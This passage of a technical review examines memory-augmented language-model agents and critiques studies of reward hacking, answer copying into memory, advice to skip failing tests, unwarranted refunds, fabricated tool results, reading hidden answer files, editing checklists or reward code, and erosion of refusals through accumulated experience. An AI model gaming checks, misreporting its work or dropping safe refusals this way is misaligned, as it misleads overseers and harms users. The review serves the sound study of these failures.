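A writer can also store a conclusion and leave out the facts behind it. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rosetta Memory*, observed this in a system that passes notes between different language models working on one question. They train one small model to write the notes and another to adapt them for the next reader, while the large models that answer stay frozen. The memory starts empty for each question and grows over two to four steps.

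In one of their examples, the question is which of two films has the younger director, *Hell to Pay* or *Darwin's Nightmare*. The writer stored both directors' names and birth years, 1965 and 1966, and left the comparison to the next model. In other cases, the writer copied a statement of the final answer into memory. A note containing only "*Darwin's Nightmare*" would let the next model answer this question, but the model couldn't check the note or use it to answer a question about the directors' ages.

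Yang and colleagues list answer copying among the common failures they saw, but they don't count the cases or show that the reward caused them. The writer receives another model's notes as input, and those notes may already state an answer, so the writer may just have passed it along.

However, their training method does little to discourage this copying. For each training question, the system makes ten attempts, keeps the best-scoring 30%, and trains the writer to imitate every note in them. If a copied answer is right, the attempt scores well and the writer is trained to imitate the copying. Because no later question uses the same memory, the training doesn't penalize a note that works only once.

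A persistent bank would change this, depending on how often tasks repeat. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of tasks without help. An entry describing a general method raises this to 70% on every task. An entry containing one task's answer raises success to 100% when that exact task returns and does nothing for the others. If a fraction r of the entry's uses are exact repeats, its average success rate is:

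```
answer entry:   r × 100% + (1 − r) × 40%
method entry:   70%
```

The answer entry earns more whenever r is above one half. Training often repeats the same tasks several times, so a high r is realistic, but a new task after training would rarely match the stored one. When the stored answer makes every attempt in a group succeed, the policy also learns nothing from that group.

One precaution is to hide later tasks from the writer. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) does this in its tests by giving the writer only the past episode. It explains that if the writer could see a later task, a gain might show only that the writer had copied the answer into memory. The paper also plants deliberate leaks to check that its safeguards catch them. Hiding later tasks prevents the writer from copying their answers, but the writer can still save the answer to a past task that later returns.

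In a milder version of the problem, the memory writer stores only what the training questions tend to cover. Wang and colleagues argue that question-based rewards give it little incentive to keep anything else. A 2026 survey, *From Long Context to Selective Memory*, similarly warns that learned memory policies may exploit regularities in benchmarks.

On LongMemEval, a test of memory for past chats, Wang and colleagues' model scored 53.3% before training. Training with question rewards alone raised this to 56.5%, and adding the information reward raised it to 67.0%. But question rewards alone lowered the score on questions about users' preferences from 70.4% to 59.3%. Judging by the percentages, this category probably had only 27 questions, so the drop amounts to about three answers. Training with the information reward alone gave the lowest overall score, 45.0%, so it can't replace the question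 rewards.

### Making later tasks easier to score on

The third shortcut is to write entries that raise later scores without improving the work. A coding agent's memory writer might store "Mark failing tests as skipped before running the test suite." If the reward is the share of tests that do not fail, later tasks that use this advice will score higher even though the code is no better.

Suppose 50% of the agent's programs pass the tests and 50% actually work. A memory entry with a helpful debugging tip raises both figures to 60%. An entry that advises skipping tests raises the pass rate to 80% but lowers the share of working programs to 40%, because the agent stops fixing the bugs that tests reveal. A memory writer rewarded for the pass rate earns a larger reward for the advice to skip tests. Subtracting the pass rate without memory doesn't help, because the bad entry still gains 30 points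 and the good one only 10. If the agent's policy is being trained too, the habit of skipping tests also gets trained into its weights.

The training experiments described here include no reports of a trained writer doing this, so it remains a prediction. Similar behavior has appeared in systems without a trained writer. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), notes about legitimate repairs to faulty tests led agents to weaken correct tests later. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models that had once exploited a loophole in a word game almost always did so again when they kept their memory between games. The inflated grades that Asadolahi and colleagues found are a related case. Training the writer would add direct pressure to produce such entries, because each one would raise the writer's reward.

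### An incentive to change future inputs

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives a general argument for expecting this. Its first example is a system that recommends news articles and aims to predict what users will click. The system can become more accurate by making better predictions or by changing its users, for example by narrowing their interests or driving away the ones who are hard to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour.

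An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given ample training, and hidden if it would not. A hidden incentive can have no effect for years, until a developer changes the learning algorithm and reveals it.

Their simplest demonstration used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. At each step it chooses to cooperate or defect, and receives one of these rewards:

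| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step but lowers the next step's reward by 1. Always defecting averages −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for always cooperating. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to optimize only the current reward, so it should have learned to defect. Cooperating would mean that it had found the incentive to improve its own future situation.

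With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected. Many cooperated under population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. This happened especially in large populations with frequent copying, although the reward table and the instruction to ignore the future stayed the same. Agents that had cooperated earlier were in a better position when the copying step compared scores, so their weights spread.

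Some agents cooperated even when copying took place after every step, so a longer time horizon was not the only cause. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the algorithm picked up a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated and is already receiving the benefit. A simple learner with no copying step showed the same effect in 10 of 30 runs, though only from specially chosen starting conditions.

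They also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. These experiments used very small models in environments designed to contain the incentive. They show that changing the algorithm can reveal the incentive, but not how often this happens in larger systems.

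For an agent with a memory bank, the incentive is present from the start, because anything the agent stores becomes part of its later inputs. Whether training reveals it depends on which part of the system is rewarded for later results. Muhtar and colleagues' policy is rewarded only for its current attempt, which should mostly hide the incentive from it. Their writer is rewarded for later attempts, so training directly encourages it to influence them. By analogy with the 2020 experiments, developers could also reveal the incentive by training several complete systems and keeping the one with the best final score. This would favour any system whose bank happened to contain entries that exploit the reward.

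### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, gives each of several learners its own copy of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still gives up 0.5 now, but the benefit of 1 goes to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating helps a rival in the copying step. This works only if there are more copies of the environment than steps between comparisons, so that no learner returns to a copy it has improved before the next comparison.

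Context swapping brought behaviour in both simple tests close to that of ordinary training, except in small populations with very frequent copying. With ten learners and copying after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping failed in the news recommender. Population-based training changed the users about as much with swapping as without it, and swapping made ordinary training less effective. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit this environment because the copies of the environment diverge. Once each copy has a different set of users, a learner moved from another copy may need to behave differently to do well.

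### Would exchanging memory banks help?

Krueger and colleagues did not study memory banks, so applying their method here is an inference. Suppose several agents train in parallel, each with its own writer and policy, and each passes its memory bank to the next agent after every task. Suppose also that writing an entry lowers an agent's current score by 0.05 and raises later scores by 0.2 in total. An agent that kept its bank would gain 0.15 overall, but an agent that passes it on loses 0.05 and the next agent gets the 0.2.

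Swapping would remove the incentive to write entries that exploit the reward, but also the incentive to write useful ones, because it redirects any benefit, whether it comes from better work or from a loophole. A news recommender can do its job without changing its users, whereas a memory writer has to change what the agent reads later. If writing never increased its reward, the writer would learn to store nothing.

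A developer could restore the incentive by crediting each writer with later results, whichever agent achieves them. But this also restores the reward for exploiting loopholes. If a writer recorded that the automatic checker accepts an empty file, every agent that read the entry would score higher, and the writer would get the credit.

Exchanging banks would work better against tricks that depend on one pair of learners. A writer and policy that always train together could settle on a shorthand that other policies misread, or on wording that triggers a habit peculiar to that policy. Such entries would earn little if the writer's reward came from other agents. Reading banks from several writers might also reduce the dependence on exact wording that Feng and colleagues measured. The agents would need separate weights, because copies of the same model would share shorthand and habits.

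Systems with only one set of weights can hide part of the incentive in another way. Fei and colleagues train a writer on successive stretches of a conversation, with the reader frozen. For each stretch, eight attempts start from identical copies of the memory bank. They note that an error already in the bank affects all eight attempts, so it mostly cancels when GRPO compares them. The benefit of an earlier entry that exploits the reward should cancel for the same reason, so the writer gets little credit for making later stretches easier.

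An entry can still earn credit in the stretch where the writer adds it. The system then keeps only the highest-scoring of the eight banks for the next stretch. This selection resembles the copying step in population-based training, except that the system copies banks instead of weights. An entry that exploits the reward could therefore persist even if it never earned credit again.

Delay would also make exchanging banks harder. If an entry can go unused for 50 steps, an agent would have to stay away from its old bank for at least that long. If agents switched banks after every step, that would require more than 50 agents and banks. The banks would meanwhile become less alike, as the groups of users did in the news recommender, so an agent that had been working from notes about kitchens might receive advice about online shops.

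## Do remembered successes spread reward hacking and weaken safe behaviour?

MemCoRL's retrieval policy invented evidence because training rewarded it for doing so. An agent with frozen weights can also pick up bad habits by reading records of its own successes. Those records show which actions scored well, but they rarely include a request the agent should have refused. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term misevolution for cases where an agent changes itself through experience and ends up behaving in harmful ways nobody intended. In memory misevolution, the change is in the agent's memory. The main experiments on it froze the models' weights, so any change in behaviour came from the prompt.

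### Fewer refusals after coding practice

Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent called SE-Agent 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs to fix. The agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on the problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts into a memory that carried over between rounds. They then put the final memory in the model's prompt and tested the model on 160 requests for malicious software, such as spyware and ransomware.

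Without memory, the model refused 159 of the 160 requests (99.4%) and fulfilled one (0.6%). With memory, it refused 87 (54.4%), and 33 attacks succeeded (20.6%). The other 40 answers were neither refusals nor successful attacks. The agent's success rate on a set of 50 SWE-bench problems rose from 46% to 60% with memory, so a developer who looked only at coding scores would have kept it.

Qwen2.5-72B showed a similar drop after practising on harmless programming exercises with a different memory system, AgentNet. Its refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9%, and the attack success rate rose from 53.1% to 75.0%.

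It isn't clear how much of these drops came from the lessons. Without memory, SE-Agent's instructions were a single sentence calling the model a helpful coding assistant. The version with memory was far longer and also encouraged the model to learn from previous successful tasks. These surrounding instructions matter, because the refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9% with the same memory when the researchers added a warning that the memories were for reference only. Even without any memories in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B refused 46.3% of requests in one of the paper's experiments and 36.3% of the same requests in another.

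### How a refund becomes a rule

The same researchers wrote 40 test cases, ten each about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent reads a history of earlier interactions and then answers a new request. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, each with three successes and three failures.

In one customer service case, the prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 out of 100. According to the history, refunds succeeded 99.5% of the time and explanations of company policy succeeded 2% of the time. One customer received an item in the wrong colour, got a refund and gave a score of 95. Another only asked about the return policy, got a refund anyway and gave a score of 99. When a new customer asked about the exchange policy, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded their latest order, citing the 99.5% success rate and the earlier refund to someone who had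 only asked a question.

A refund makes sense when the item is wrong. But the success rate is calculated over all refunds, whether or not the customer had a reason to get one. The agent therefore sees only that refunds go with high scores, and it applies that link to a customer with no complaint. Unlike the desk-lamp advice in ALFWorld, which lost its condition in a similar way, the refund rule raises the agent's score when applied too widely, so each new record makes the rule look better. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking, because the agent games the score while in use, without any training.

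The paper tests seven models and gives counts for one run. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded unsafely in 39 of the 40 cases, GPT-4.1 in 32, Claude Sonnet 4 in 23 and GPT-5 in 14. The text reports a rate of more than 60% for leading models including GPT-5, but GPT-5's rate in these counts is 35%. Some models overrode the history when the stakes were high. Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with a gunshot wound to call emergency services. Gemini 2.5 Pro, after reading records that favoured reassurance over hospital visits, told a user with the same injury to rest and breathe steadily.

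As a control, the researchers replaced the history with the sentence "There is no memory yet", and no model gave an unsafe response. However, this change also made the prompt much shorter, and the scoring favoured the control. Another language model judged whether the agent's memory had led it to an inappropriate decision, so an agent with no memory could hardly fail.

The histories were also extreme. In them, the bad action is almost always rewarded and the sensible one punished, and the prompt gives the agent a target score. The results show that many models will follow a biased history, but they don't show how often an agent would build up such a history by itself.

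### The same cases with newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) with 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Shao was also on this team, so this is not an independent replication. The report describes agents filling their own memories with successes, but also says that each of the 40 cases came with a list of experiences, so the histories were probably handcrafted again. The weights stayed frozen. The table averages the unsafe response rates of the 11 models.

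| Field | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48.2% | 80.9% |
| Customer service | 0.9% | 89.1% |
| Medicine | 0% | 63.6% |
| Finance | 0.9% | 31.8% |

The sales results conflict with the 2025 finding that models without memory never responded unsafely. GLM-4.7 responded unsafely in 80% of the sales cases without memory and 100% with it, so the history can explain only a small part of its failures. In customer service, nearly all the unsafe responses appeared only when the agent had a history to read.

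Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any field, with or without memory, so a model can read these histories and still ignore the bad rule, although ten cases per field is a small test. Across the 11 models, a warning in the prompt lowered the average from 66% to 53%.

### One hundred rounds with a simulated customer

Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service to see whether an agent would develop the refund habit by itself. Qwen2.5-72B played both the customer and the service agent. After each reply, the customer gave a score and a comment, which were saved in the agent's persistent memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten separate requests.

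The unsafe response rate stayed stable until round 60 and then rose sharply. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. The researchers conclude that it learned from this to associate refunds with good ratings.

That explanation fits the timing, but the researchers don't report rerunning the simulation without the suspect record. With only ten test requests, each changed response moves the rate by 10 percentage points, so a sudden jump may reflect a few responses. It's also unclear how the agent was scored, because the scorer's instructions in the paper describe a different situation, in which a customer gives a sales agent high marks only for lying about a drone. If the customer in the service simulation was similarly biased, the results show an agent adapting to a bad reward rather than drifting under a fair one.

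### Separating the lessons from the longer prompt

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a better control. The researchers let agents accumulate experience from harmless tasks only, on websites and in a simulated household, and then tested them on harmful requests. The agents' weights were frozen while their memory grew. In the control condition, the researchers removed the retrieved experience and lengthened the general instructions to keep the prompt the same length.

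The table averages their attack success rates over five models. BrowserART contains harmful requests for web agents, and SafeAgentBench contains dangerous household instructions.

| Test | Before experience | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART | 41.2% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| SafeAgentBench | 23.3% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

Longer instructions account for only 1.4 of the 12.2 points added on BrowserART and none of the increase on SafeAgentBench. This is good evidence that the experience itself weakened safety, even though the lessons came from harmless tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had ignored the biased service histories, went from 17% to 22% on BrowserART. It may be easier for a model to reject an obviously bad rule than to detect that many examples of completed tasks have made it more likely to act.

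The replacement text contained no worked tasks, so the comparison does not show what kind of example causes the damage. A fixed manual of harmless procedures might have had the same effect as the agent's own memories. The comparison also does not show how much of SE-Agent's much larger drop in refusals came from its lessons, because neither group ran a length-matched test on that agent.

Zhao and colleagues also examined cases in which retrieved experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved instructions for carrying out a task. Some of these instructions, such as how to light a fire, were harmless in the original setting but dangerous in the new one. In up to 17% of the BrowserART cases and 18% to 39% of the SafeAgentBench cases, depending on the model, the experience mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. The agent had seemed safe in those cases because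 it couldn't complete the harmful task, so the higher attack success rate partly reflects better skills.

Retrieving more harmless entries made GPT-4o less safe. Including records of refused requests reduced harmful actions, but agents then also refused harmless requests. A memory bank therefore needs examples of both when to refuse and when to comply.

Examples of completed tasks may also discourage an agent from admitting failure. Shao and colleagues gave two models about 1,300 stored plans and asked them to do 30 tasks with tools that didn't work. Qwen3-Coder invented results in 63.3% of cases without the plans and 73.3% with them. GPT-4.1 went from 60.0% to 70.0%, so the increase for each model was only three cases.

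### Misleading memories and biased feedback

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with memory banks that mixed correct and misleading entries. It has 108 cases in which the agent gives advice, for example about health or finance, and 83 workflow cases in which it uses tools such as email. Each case has three rounds of related requests. The agent's response goes into the memory after each round, but the agent's weights don't change. In some runs, a simulated user praises risky shortcuts and criticises cautious answers.

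The table gives the average percentage of unsafe responses.

| Cases | Feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | None | 76.2 | 77.5 | 75.2 |
| Advice | Biased | 76.2 | 84.2 | 85.5 |
| Workflow | None | 75.6 | 81.6 | 84.3 |
| Workflow | Biased | 74.5 | 85.6 | 90.1 |

These averages come from the individual model scores and differ from two of the combined averages in the paper's text. For the first round with biased feedback, the text gives 71.6%, but the scores average 75.4%. The paper therefore overstates the increase over three rounds, giving 16 points instead of about 12.

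Even that increase may not come from accumulating memories, because each round uses different requests. On the workflow cases, two models' average rose from 77.7% in the first round to 88.6% in the third without memory, and from 77.7% to 86.8% with it. The later requests were apparently harder to handle safely, and memory made almost no difference for these models.

Memory mattered much more in the advice cases. Three models averaged 40% unsafe responses in the first round without memory and 79% with it. In the third round, the figures were 51% and 75%. Removing the memory also shortened the prompt, but the misleading entries often contained the advice the judge was checking for, so prompt length is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

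The clearest sign of harm from accumulated experience is the effect of biased feedback within the same round. By round three, biased feedback had raised unsafe responses by 10 points in the advice cases and 6 points in the workflow cases. The researchers supplied both the misleading entries and the biased user, so the benchmark does not measure how often these conditions arise in ordinary use.

Xie and colleagues also let agents correct memory entries. In the first round of the advice cases, safety instructions lowered unsafe responses from 76% to 56%, and adding a correction tool and web search lowered them to 38%. Most models became less accurate at spotting misleading entries over later rounds.

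### Does one hack lead to another?

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* measured repeated hacking over ten consecutive games of Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word. The agent could browse a set of files, one of which contained the answer, and reading that file counted as a hack. The agent's weights were frozen, and its memory was the full record of earlier games in its prompt. Nobody edited this record, and it didn't carry over from one ten-game run to the next.

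Each model played 20 runs. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all hacked, often only after several games, while Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 did not. The paper's text gives no exact repeat rate, but it describes a second hack as almost certain after the first and reports a substantially higher hacking rate after a hack than overall.

That difference could appear even if an agent forgot everything between games. Suppose that the location of the answer file varies between runs. In half the runs, the file is easy to find and the agent hacks in 90% of games. In the other half, the file is hard to find and the agent hacks in 10%. The overall rate is 50%, but the chance of a hack in the game after a hack is:

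```
(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82
```

A hack in one game is evidence that the file is easy to find, so it predicts another hack without causing it. Pooling results from models that hack at different rates would have the same effect. The overall hacking rate also includes early games, before the agent has found the file, which makes it lower than the rate after a hack.

Memory probably contributed. In one run, Gemini's reasoning mentions a file it had decrypted in the previous game and the possibility of trying the same approach again. But remembering where to find an answer is different from becoming more willing to cheat. To separate the two, researchers could erase the record of the hack while leaving the files unchanged, or tell a new agent where the file is without showing it any earlier hacks. The paper reports neither comparison.

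### If the rewards also changed the weights

Remembering a reward hack could make it common enough for training to reinforce. Suppose a policy without memory discovers a hack in 1 of 10,000 attempts. A group of eight attempts then has a 0.08% chance of containing the hack, so GRPO would almost never reinforce it. If a memory entry raises the rate to 50%, 99.6% of groups will contain the hack, and training will make it more likely whenever it succeeds and honest attempts fail. If the memory writer also stores these successes, the memory bank and the weights reinforce each other, as they can with wrong answers.

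Models may be slow to learn such shortcuts from training alone. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of loophole, Qwen models learned to exploit the loopholes very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for reward hacks. A memory entry describing a past hack might have a similar effect to that request, although the experiment didn't involve a memory bank.

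EMPO2 deletes tips before some updates, which could teach the policy to hack even when the entry describing the hack is not in its prompt. Ordinary memory-free attempts, such as those in Complementary RL, would discourage the hack only if some of them used it and scored worse than the others. If the reward doesn't distinguish the hack from real success, these attempts would reinforce it too.

Training could make an agent less likely to refuse unsafe requests even if it never learns to hack its reward. Ordinary tasks reward the agent for finishing, so training on them gives it no practice at refusing. Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe after training on coding problems the models had written themselves, even though the researchers found nothing harmful in the training data they checked. Those models had no persistent memory bank. The result suggests that training could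 add to the loss of refusals seen in agents with frozen weights, but it doesn't show how large the combined effect would be.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) is older and much smaller, but it is the closest test of remembered hacks with weight updates. It let models see their previous attempts and rewards, reflect on them and try again. In one task, a model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did in 2% of runs with reflection.

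The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on high-scoring attempts from a series of tasks that rewarded cheating. They tested it, without reflection, on a new task in which it could rewrite the code that calculated its reward. Models trained on attempts found through reflection occasionally rewrote this code in two of three repetitions, while models trained on attempts made without reflection never did. But two of the three repetitions without reflection stopped early because they had produced too few successful hacks, so those models received less training on cheating. That difference would be partly how the effect works, since reflection supplied hacks that training could then reinforce.

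McKee-Reid and colleagues kept earlier attempts only within a single prompt, so their experiment had no persistent memory bank that could keep supplying hacks as the policy changed. None of these studies trains a policy on attempts guided by such a bank, then removes the bank and measures whether the policy still hacks or still refuses harmful requests. A direct test would start with two identical policies, train one with a remembered hack in its bank and the other without that hack, and then test both without memory.

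## Does it help to train the policy and the memory in turns?

Alternating training is one precaution against the faults that a policy and a memory bank can reinforce in each other. One part stays fixed while the other learns, and then they swap. The earlier example with two numbers suggested that taking turns allows larger steps, but that very long turns can be worse than training both parts at once. Few experiments have tested this on real agents.

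The broadest comparison comes from *CoEvo-Mem*, which alternates between updating a retriever and updating a persistent memory bank. It freezes the language models that answer questions, reword queries and write memories, so the comparison tests alternating updates without training the policy.

### How CoEvo-Mem chooses memories

The system searches its bank for entries with a similar meaning and, separately, for entries with matching keywords. A question about an error code needs exact words, while a question about someone's plans may share no words with the entry that answers it. For each query, a frozen language model writes up to three rewordings for each search and proposes how much weight each search should get, such as 0.6 for meaning and 0.4 for keywords. A small network called the router then adjusts these weights, with an adjustment that starts at zero when training begins. If the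 router learns to double the odds in favour of meaning, the weights in this example become 0.75 and 0.25.

Each entry also has a utility score, which estimates how much it has helped so far. With one rewording per search, the system ranks entries by:

```
score =   meaning weight / (60 + rank by meaning)
        + keyword weight / (60 + rank by keywords)
        + 0.15 / (60 + rank by utility)
```

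Utility counts for much less than relevance, but it can change the order of entries with similar relevance. For example, an entry ranked third in both searches and first in utility gets a score of 0.0183, slightly more than the 0.0181 for an entry ranked first in both searches but thirtieth in utility. The system then adds entries that come just before or after the top-ranked ones in time, ranks everything again, and passes the top few to the answering model.

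To train the router, the system samples mixing weights at random around the router's current output. If the resulting answer gets a higher reward than the recent average, training makes those weights more likely. A penalty keeps the router close to the frozen model's proposal.

### One utility update

After a task, the utility Q of each retrieved entry changes by:

```
change = 0.3 × ( R × u + 0.35 × Q_new − Q )
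```

R is the reward, from 0 to 1, and u is a frozen language model's judgement, also from 0 to 1, of how much the entry contributed. The system also writes a new entry about the attempt. Its starting utility, Q_new, is the average utility of the retrieved entries.

Suppose the system retrieves entry A, with a utility of 0.6, and entry B, with a utility of 0.2. Q_new is then 0.4, so the middle term is 0.14. The frozen model rates A's contribution at 0.9 and B's at 0.1.

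| | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Utility before | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Utility after a success (R = 1) | 0.732 | 0.212 |
| Utility after a failure (R = 0) | 0.462 | 0.182 |

Part of the change also spreads along links between entries. A link based on similar meaning passes on 80% of it, so an entry linked only to A would gain about 0.106 after the success, even though the answering model never read that entry. This lets the bank learn from fewer tasks, but a wrong judgement about A spreads in the same way.

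The new entry starts with a score of 0.4 whether the attempt succeeded or failed. A bad lesson can therefore keep a respectable score until later tasks retrieve the entry and lower the score.

### What the schedule comparison found

*CoEvo-Mem* switches between training the router and updating the memory bank only after a full pass through the training tasks. The bank is read-only during a router pass, and the router stays fixed during a memory pass, when the bank changes after every task. In five of the seven settings tested, training took four alternating passes, starting with memory. The other two settings took 15 and 17 passes. Both the router and the bank were frozen for the final test.

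The developers compared this schedule with two others that gave each part the same number of updates. Simultaneous training updated the router and the bank during the same passes. Two-stage training finished all the router's updates before starting the bank's. The table gives percentage scores, with the standard deviation across runs where the paper reports one.

| Setting | Alternating | Simultaneous | Two-stage |
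|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 68.33 ± 3.11 | 66.67 | 63.33 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 55.24 ± 1.34 | 52.38 | 51.43 |
| Operating-system tasks (LifelongAgentBench) | 76.00 ± 0.82 | 75.00 | 74.00 |
| Questions with images (MMMU Pro) | 55.49 ± 1.27 | 53.95 | 52.60 |
| Function calls, no extended reasoning (BFCL) | 45.33 ± 2.05 | 44.33 | 43.33 |
| Function calls, extended reasoning (BFCL) | 64.69 ± 0.93 | 61.39 | 60.06 |
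| Long conversations (LoCoMo) | 81.71 | 79.65 | 78.76 |
| Mean | 63.83 | 61.91 | 60.50 |

Alternating training came first in every setting. On average, it beat simultaneous training by 1.92 points and two-stage training by 3.33. Simultaneous training came second every time and never collapsed, so training in turns helped here but wasn't necessary for stability.

Alternating training's lead over simultaneous training exceeds the alternating system's standard deviation between runs in four of the six settings that report one, and is about half of it in the other two. The simultaneous and two-stage versions have no error estimates, and LoCoMo has none for any schedule, so nobody can properly test whether the gaps are due to chance. Some test sets are also small. LiveCodeBench had 35 test problems, so its gap of 2.86 points is one problem per run. On GPQA Diamond, with 40 questions, the gap is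 less than one question.

Alternating training won in all seven settings, which is better evidence than any single gap. If alternating and simultaneous training were equally good and the settings were independent, alternating would win all seven only once in 128 times. But the settings are not fully independent, since two of them use the same function-calling benchmark. The developers may also have tuned the system with the alternating schedule.

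Two-stage training was also at a disadvantage because it ended with changes to the bank, so the router never trained on the bank it would use in the test. In six of the seven settings, the alternating schedule ended with a router pass, so some of its 3.33-point lead may come from which part trained last. On MMMU Pro, however, both schedules ended with changes to the bank and alternating still led by 2.89 points, which suggests that alternating itself has some benefit.

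Matching the number of updates also favours alternating training in one respect. Each alternating pass changes only one part, so the agent has to attempt twice as many tasks to give both parts as many updates as they get in simultaneous training. With an equal number of attempts, simultaneous training could have made twice as many updates and might have closed a two-point gap.

### A robot that learned only in turns

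*T2Mem* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger benefit in robotics. The robot's memory consists of small networks inside its policy, whose weights change as the robot watches a scene. These weights reset at the start of every episode, so the robot has no persistent memory bank, but its learned method of storing and retrieving information carries over.

The robot learns by imitating expert demonstrations. It first trains for 20,000 steps without memory to learn basic movements. Training then alternates between 500 updates to the memory mechanism and 500 updates to the policy, with the other held fixed each time. The temporary weights keep recording each episode in both phases.

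Liu and colleagues compared this schedule with joint training on two tasks. In VideoUnmask, the robot sees coloured cubes before containers cover them, then has to lift the container hiding a given colour. In MoveCube, it has to move a cube by the method it saw in a demonstration, such as pushing it or hooking it with a tool. The robot trained in turns succeeded in 84% of attempts at VideoUnmask and 71% at MoveCube. After the same 2,000 training steps, the jointly trained robot did about as well as one with no memory. Too few updates cannot explain this failure, because joint training updated both parts at every step and so gave each part twice as many updates as the alternating run did.

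Liu and colleagues suggest that each part kept adapting to the other's changing output and never settled. Alternatively, the policy may have learned to ignore the memory while it was still useless, which left the memory with little training signal. Alternating training avoids this problem because the policy can't change during a memory phase, so only a better memory can reduce the error. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

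After alternating training, the robot used what it had stored. In VideoUnmask, it chose the correct container in all 300 attempts with the right memory, in 101 with an empty memory, and in one with a memory of a conflicting scene. Choosing at random among the three containers would succeed about 100 times in 300.

The comparison covers only two tasks and one set of learning rates, and it doesn't report how much results varied between training runs. Smaller steps might have made joint training work, as they did in the example with two numbers. Over a full set of 16 tasks, the alternating system raised average success from 17.9% to 56.8%, but that test didn't include a jointly trained version.

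### When the model never gets a turn

Zhang and colleagues' MemRL is the limiting case, in which the model never changes. Only the bank does, gaining a summary of each new attempt and updating a value for each entry. The retriever finds entries similar to the task and ranks them by an equal mix of similarity and value. After an attempt, the value Q of each retrieved entry moves towards the reward:

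```
new Q = Q + 0.3 × (reward − Q)
```

Suppose an entry leads to success on 70% of tasks of a certain kind, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. While the model and the mix of tasks stay the same, the success rate stays at 70%, and each update removes 30% of the expected error in the entry's value. A value that starts at 0 will average 0.21 after one update, 0.36 after two and 0.68 after ten.

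This result concerns the average, and any single value keeps fluctuating because each new reward moves it 30% of the way toward that reward. In this example, the value's standard deviation settles at about 0.19, so an entry with a 70% success rate may often rank below one with a 60% rate. Entries that the retriever stops choosing keep their last value.

An entry's overall value also depends on which tasks retrieve it, while retrieval depends on the values. Zhang and colleagues argue that this circular process converges too. They treat retrieval and value updates as alternating steps that raise a single objective, which is the expected value of the retrieved entries minus a penalty for departing from retrieval by similarity. But the objective uses estimated values, so an update that corrects an overestimate from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the objective, and the guarantee for alternating steps does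 not apply. The convergence result is secure for a fixed entry and a fixed kind of task, but not for the memory bank as a whole.

In practice, the bank was fairly stable. Zhang and colleagues measured forgetting on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, as the share of current failures on questions the agent had previously answered correctly. The average was 4.1% for MemRL and 5.1% for MemP, another memory system with a frozen model. MemRL's average rose to 7.3% when they removed its similarity threshold and the step that puts similarity and value on a common scale.

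When the model is frozen, its own ability limits what the memory can achieve. On ALFWorld, MemRL raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 77.7% to 94.9%, but GPT-4o-mini reached only 44.0%, up from 27.8%. A very weak model produces almost no useful experience for the memory bank. GPT-4o-mini answers about 4% of Humanity's Last Exam correctly. Zhang and colleagues considered this too little for reliable values, so they used a stronger model on that benchmark. Training can raise the limit. In Ye and Yu's ALFWorld comparison, an agent trained with GRPO did far better than a frozen agent with written reflections.

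A frozen model also depends on tasks being similar if it is to benefit from memories of other tasks. On operating-system tasks, MemRL solved 80.4% at least once when it could use those memories, and 71.4% when it could use only feedback from the same task. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the questions have little in common, the figures were 60.6% and 61.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute MemRL's gain on that exam to memorising solutions to repeated questions.

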